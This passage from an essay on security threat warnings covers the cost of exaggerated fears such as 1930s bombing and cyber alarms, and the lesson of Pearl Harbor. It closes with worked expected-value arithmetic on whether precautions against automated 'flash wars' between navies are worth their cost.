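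The fear of bombing did much more harm. Lawson cites the historian Tami Davis Biddle, who found that fear of a massive German air attack weighed heavily in Britain's decision not to confront Hitler sooner. Exaggerated talk of flash wars could also do harm, for instance by convincing a government that its enemies are about to automate and that it must automate first.

It is unclear how much money the cyber warnings cost. The Cato Institute's *Cyber Delusion* puts the Pentagon's spending on cyber security at less than 1 percent of its budget in 2013, and perhaps only 0.1 percent in 2019. Reid's *The Birth of a Domain* says the American government's cyber budget is comparable to its budget for nuclear bombers, missiles and submarines. The two estimates presumably cover different kinds of spending.

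The original Pearl Harbor shows the harm that can come from ignoring a correct warning. American studies and war games had shown that a surprise attack on Oahu was possible, and had even predicted the day of the week and the direction it would come from, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Preparing for a Digital Pearl Harbor*. The Japanese still found the fleet crowded together and unready.

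A precaution can be worth its cost even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose the chance of a flash war in the next decade is 1 percent, the war would do $500 billion of damage, and a rule that keeps opposing boats further apart would halve the risk. The rule is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, and should be adopted if it costs $100 million. Even if the chance of war were only 0.1 percent, the rule would be worth $250 million, still more than its cost. But at either probability, a $50 billion programme that reduced the risk by the same amount would cost more than it was worth.

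Precautions can also be dangerous. If keeping the boats apart made a navy 1 percentage point more likely to lose something worth $300 billion, the expected cost would be $3 billion, more than the rule is worth. A direct telephone line between the two navies does not have this drawback. In 1999, Quiggin recommended fixing most computers only as problems appeared. That approach makes sense when the first failure is a wrong date on a bus ticket, but not when it could sink a frigate.
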